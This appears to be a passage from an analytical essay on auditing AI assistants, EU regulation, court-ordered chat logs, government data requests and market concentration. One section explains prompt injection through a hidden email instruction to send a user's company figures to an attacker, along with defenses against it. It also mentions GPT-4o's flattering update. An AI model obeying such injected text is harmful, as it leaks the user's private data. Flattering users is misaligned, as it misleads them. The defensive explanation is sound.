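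Users can help by donating their data. Dash and colleagues studied 80 people's ChatGPT histories this way, so their results describe real users' interactions with an assistant. But people who volunteer differ from those who don't, and they may delete their most sensitive chats before donating. A donated chat also shows the hotel ChatGPT recommended but not the cheaper one it passed over. A browser extension could fill part of this gap by sending the same question from a fresh account at the same time and recording both answers.

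Auditors can also build up histories in test accounts, as the test for steering would require, and change one detail at a time. But a convincing history takes months to create, the account needs an inbox full of plausible email, and the invented history may lack the detail that would have triggered the problem. A developer might also recognise a group of accounts with nearly identical histories and block them, or treat them better than ordinary users.

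With a volunteer's consent, an auditor could use Google's import tools to load the same chat history into several new Gemini accounts within a day, though Google probably didn't design the tools for this. The auditor could then run a controlled experiment with a real person's history. The new accounts would still lack anything Gemini had learned from the volunteer's use of other Google services, and the volunteer's private chats would be stored in several more places.

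| Method | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Donated histories | Real users and real conversations | Doesn't show what the assistant left out |
| Test accounts with built-up histories | Auditors can change one detail at a time | Invented lives, which the developer may recognise |
| Developer's own records | Covers many users and the systems behind the answers | The developer supplies the data, and the law limits the purpose |

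Only the last method could show how a chatbot produced its answers across millions of accounts. Until 2026, researchers had no legal right to such data from an AI chatbot.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is separate from the Digital Markets Act, which governs gatekeepers. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot subject to the extra duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

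OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the *systemic risks* of its service, including risks to elections, minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights. It must also undergo independent audits and publish a searchable record of its ads. For personalised answers, the most useful duty is in Article 40, which lets researchers vetted by the authorities request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or check whether its measures against them work.

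A vetted researcher might ask how often ChatGPT recommends one travel company to people with and without memory switched on. She would have to present this as research into a systemic risk, which may be possible because the Act counts consumer protection among the fundamental rights that companies must consider. Researchers without vetting can get only data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, from which they can learn almost nothing about private conversations.

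It also isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no search. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not the messaging service. OpenAI could make a similar distinction, although the Act also requires it to assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one.

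If the duties cover only search, researchers could study which hotels ChatGPT finds on the web but perhaps not how its memory of Ruth affects the final choice. That would leave out much of what makes an assistant harder to audit than a search engine. Companies can also restrict access to data that researchers have a legal right to see. Burnat and Davidson found in earlier work that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restricted access to their data in ways that prevented independent checks.

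Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation makes it more plausible that the Commission will later name OpenAI a gatekeeper, since the Digital Markets Act also covers search engines. Gatekeeper status would require a harder test, but it could give ChatGPT's users the continuous portability they lack.

### Deleted chats in court

Courts can already demand a developer's records. In late 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other publishers joined later. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how it had used their articles.

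On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. OpenAI told users about the order on 5 June, more than three weeks later, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the court's order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not Enterprise or Edu. In Zou's survey, people said they would pay about $11 a month to keep staff from reading their chats, but no individual plan was exempt from the order.

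OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) notes that the two sides negotiated the change and that OpenAI had to retain what it had already set aside. In October 2025, OpenAI was still storing some user data from April to September. It said only a small legal and security team could open the data, and that it would not give it to the Times or the court at that time.

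A second dispute concerned older chats. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Judge Wang ordered it to hand over the full sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in early January 2026, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

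Stein reasoned that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order gave users enough privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers. Removing names helps, but a long conversation about someone's job, town and illness may still identify them.

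The fight over evidence continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly withholding datasets and chat logs, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They also accused it of deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling that could decide the case without a trial.

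The case sets users' privacy against the developer's accountability. The publishers can't prove what ChatGPT told people without records, and nobody asked the people whose conversations are in them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer, who argues that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it for less time. That would protect users better than a legal fight later, but it would leave less evidence for anyone investigating the company.

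### What governments ask for

Police and other government agencies ask developers for information about particular users, and the developers publish counts of these requests twice a year. A *content request*, such as a search warrant, is for conversations or files, while a *non-content request* is for details such as a name or payment record.

| Requests received | OpenAI, July–December 2024 | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
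|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

The newest numbers come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Content requests to OpenAI grew elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than its user base. Investigators have apparently learned that chat logs can be useful to them. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic complied with both content requests it received, which affected eight accounts. It had reported no requests in the first half of that year.

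These numbers are tiny for services with so many users. They exclude national security demands, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. The counts also don't show how much each request revealed. One warrant for an account that has handled someone's work, health and family problems could reveal more than warrants for several separate services.

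OpenAI's policy is to require valid legal process before giving governments user data, unless someone's life or physical safety is in danger. In April 2026 it also published a procedure for lawyers who want user data in civil cases, and promised to notify users first where it legally can (OpenAI, 2026). Ruth's records could therefore become evidence in a dispute that has nothing to do with OpenAI.

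### Break-ins

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk.

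Монахова also notes in *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic*, a Russian news report, that the intruders did not get into conversations with Claude or the source code of its models. The incident is therefore evidence that a leading developer's office systems were vulnerable and that the separation between those systems and users' chats held this time. It isn't evidence about how well the chats would withstand a direct attack.

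### Instructions hidden in an email

An attacker may be able to misuse an assistant's access without breaking into anything. A language model receives both the user's request and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this *prompt injection*. Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT to summarise her unread mail, and one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to find her firm's quarterly figures and send them to the sender. If the model follows that instruction, it will use permissions that Ruth granted.

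The attack can steal information when an assistant has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Memory can make the damage last longer. If the assistant saves a hostile instruction from an email as a fact about Ruth, it may still follow that instruction weeks after she deletes the email.

Developers can train models to ignore instructions in the material they read, and run filters that look for such instructions. Both lower the risk without eliminating it, because an attacker can keep rewording the text. Narrow permissions are more dependable. If an assistant can read Ruth's mail but can't send any, it is much harder for an attacker to use it to steal her data, though it may still be able to leak data by opening a web address.

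A developer can also require the user's approval before an assistant sends a message or spends money, as OpenAI's Codex does before it uses a new site. Approval works only while users read what they approve, and someone who sees the same question twenty times a day will stop reading it. In a stricter design, one model reads the stranger's email and passes only a date or an amount to a second model, which has access to Ruth's accounts but never sees the email. This protects her well but makes the assistant worse at tasks that depend on the full message.

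Google's security objection to opening Android is partly about this kind of attack.

### The case for a few large developers

These risks can also be an argument for concentration. A large developer can afford specialists who look for hidden instructions full-time, and when they find a new trick, one update can protect all its users. The same trick might keep working for months against a small company's assistant.

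Large developers are also easier to watch. In June 2026 a coalition of American state attorneys general sent OpenAI a broad subpoena about its advertising, data handling and effects on children and older people, according to PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal story. A coalition couldn't investigate fifty companies as thoroughly as it can investigate one.

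Some legal duties apply only to services above a certain size. If 400 million Europeans used 20 assistants with 20 million users each, none would reach the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million, and researchers would have no right to any of their internal data. Splitting up the market could therefore remove oversight as well as concentrated power. Legislators could lower the threshold, but a company of ten people couldn't meet the same obligations as OpenAI.

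The argument depends on regulators using their access, since a visible company still escapes oversight if nobody inspects it. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit can become a ritual, because the auditor and the company may both benefit from the appearance of rigour.

### Privacy

For privacy, the number of copies matters more than the number of developers. Suppose one company holds the context of 100 million people and has a 1% chance each year of leaking all of it. On average, a million people a year are exposed. If ten equally secure companies each hold the context of 10 million people, the average is still a million, but the leaks are smaller and more frequent. If the smaller companies are three times as likely to leak their data, the average rises to three million.

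If each person gives her full context to three companies instead of one, her yearly risk of a breach rises from 1% to almost 3%, even if all three have equally good security. Portability and shared access can have this effect if the old copies remain, so a right to move context needs to include an easy way to delete them.

A legal demand affects fewer people when each developer holds a smaller store of user data. The 2025 preservation order affected ordinary ChatGPT users because of a copyright dispute between other parties, but it did not affect Claude's users. If one developer had served everyone, the order would have covered all of them. On balance, privacy gives no clear reason to prefer a concentrated or a divided market. Keeping data for less time and making fewer copies would help in both.

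### Safety

Harmful behaviour by the assistants themselves is probably easier to prevent when there are a few well-inspected developers than when there are many that nobody has time to inspect. In April 2025, OpenAI's decision to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update fixed the problem for all of ChatGPT's users, though the company had also exposed them to it by releasing the update.

Concentration therefore helps only if there is independent inspection, which also mattered most in Burnat and Davidson's model. Without it, a shared fault just reaches more people at once. Users already share that exposure, but Europe's first audits of ChatGPT under the DSA have yet to happen and may not cover its memory.

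### Political influence

Concentration looks most worrying when it comes to political influence. The largest persuasion experiment suggested that a developer gains little from knowing each voter well. It gains much more from reaching many voters. If half of an electorate used one assistant and it moved 1% of those users from one candidate to another, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point. If voters instead used ten assistants that leaned in different directions, some of the effects would cancel out.

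Such a shift would also be hard to detect, because it would happen across millions of private conversations. Vetted researchers may study systemic risks, including risks to elections, but they would have to know what to look for, and their results might come after the vote.

Users' dependence on an assistant can also protect its developer from oversight. A government will hesitate to suspend an assistant that its own staff and millions of voters use every day, particularly if they would lose years of context. The threat of suspension is more credible when a rival can take over. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic in February 2026 partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it.

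The Pentagon's reason was that Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards. A government can use its power over developers for bad purposes as well as good ones, and it has few developers to persuade if there are only two or three. A large developer's visibility makes it easy to regulate, but also easy to pressure. If there were more developers, users could switch when one gave in, provided they could take their context with them.
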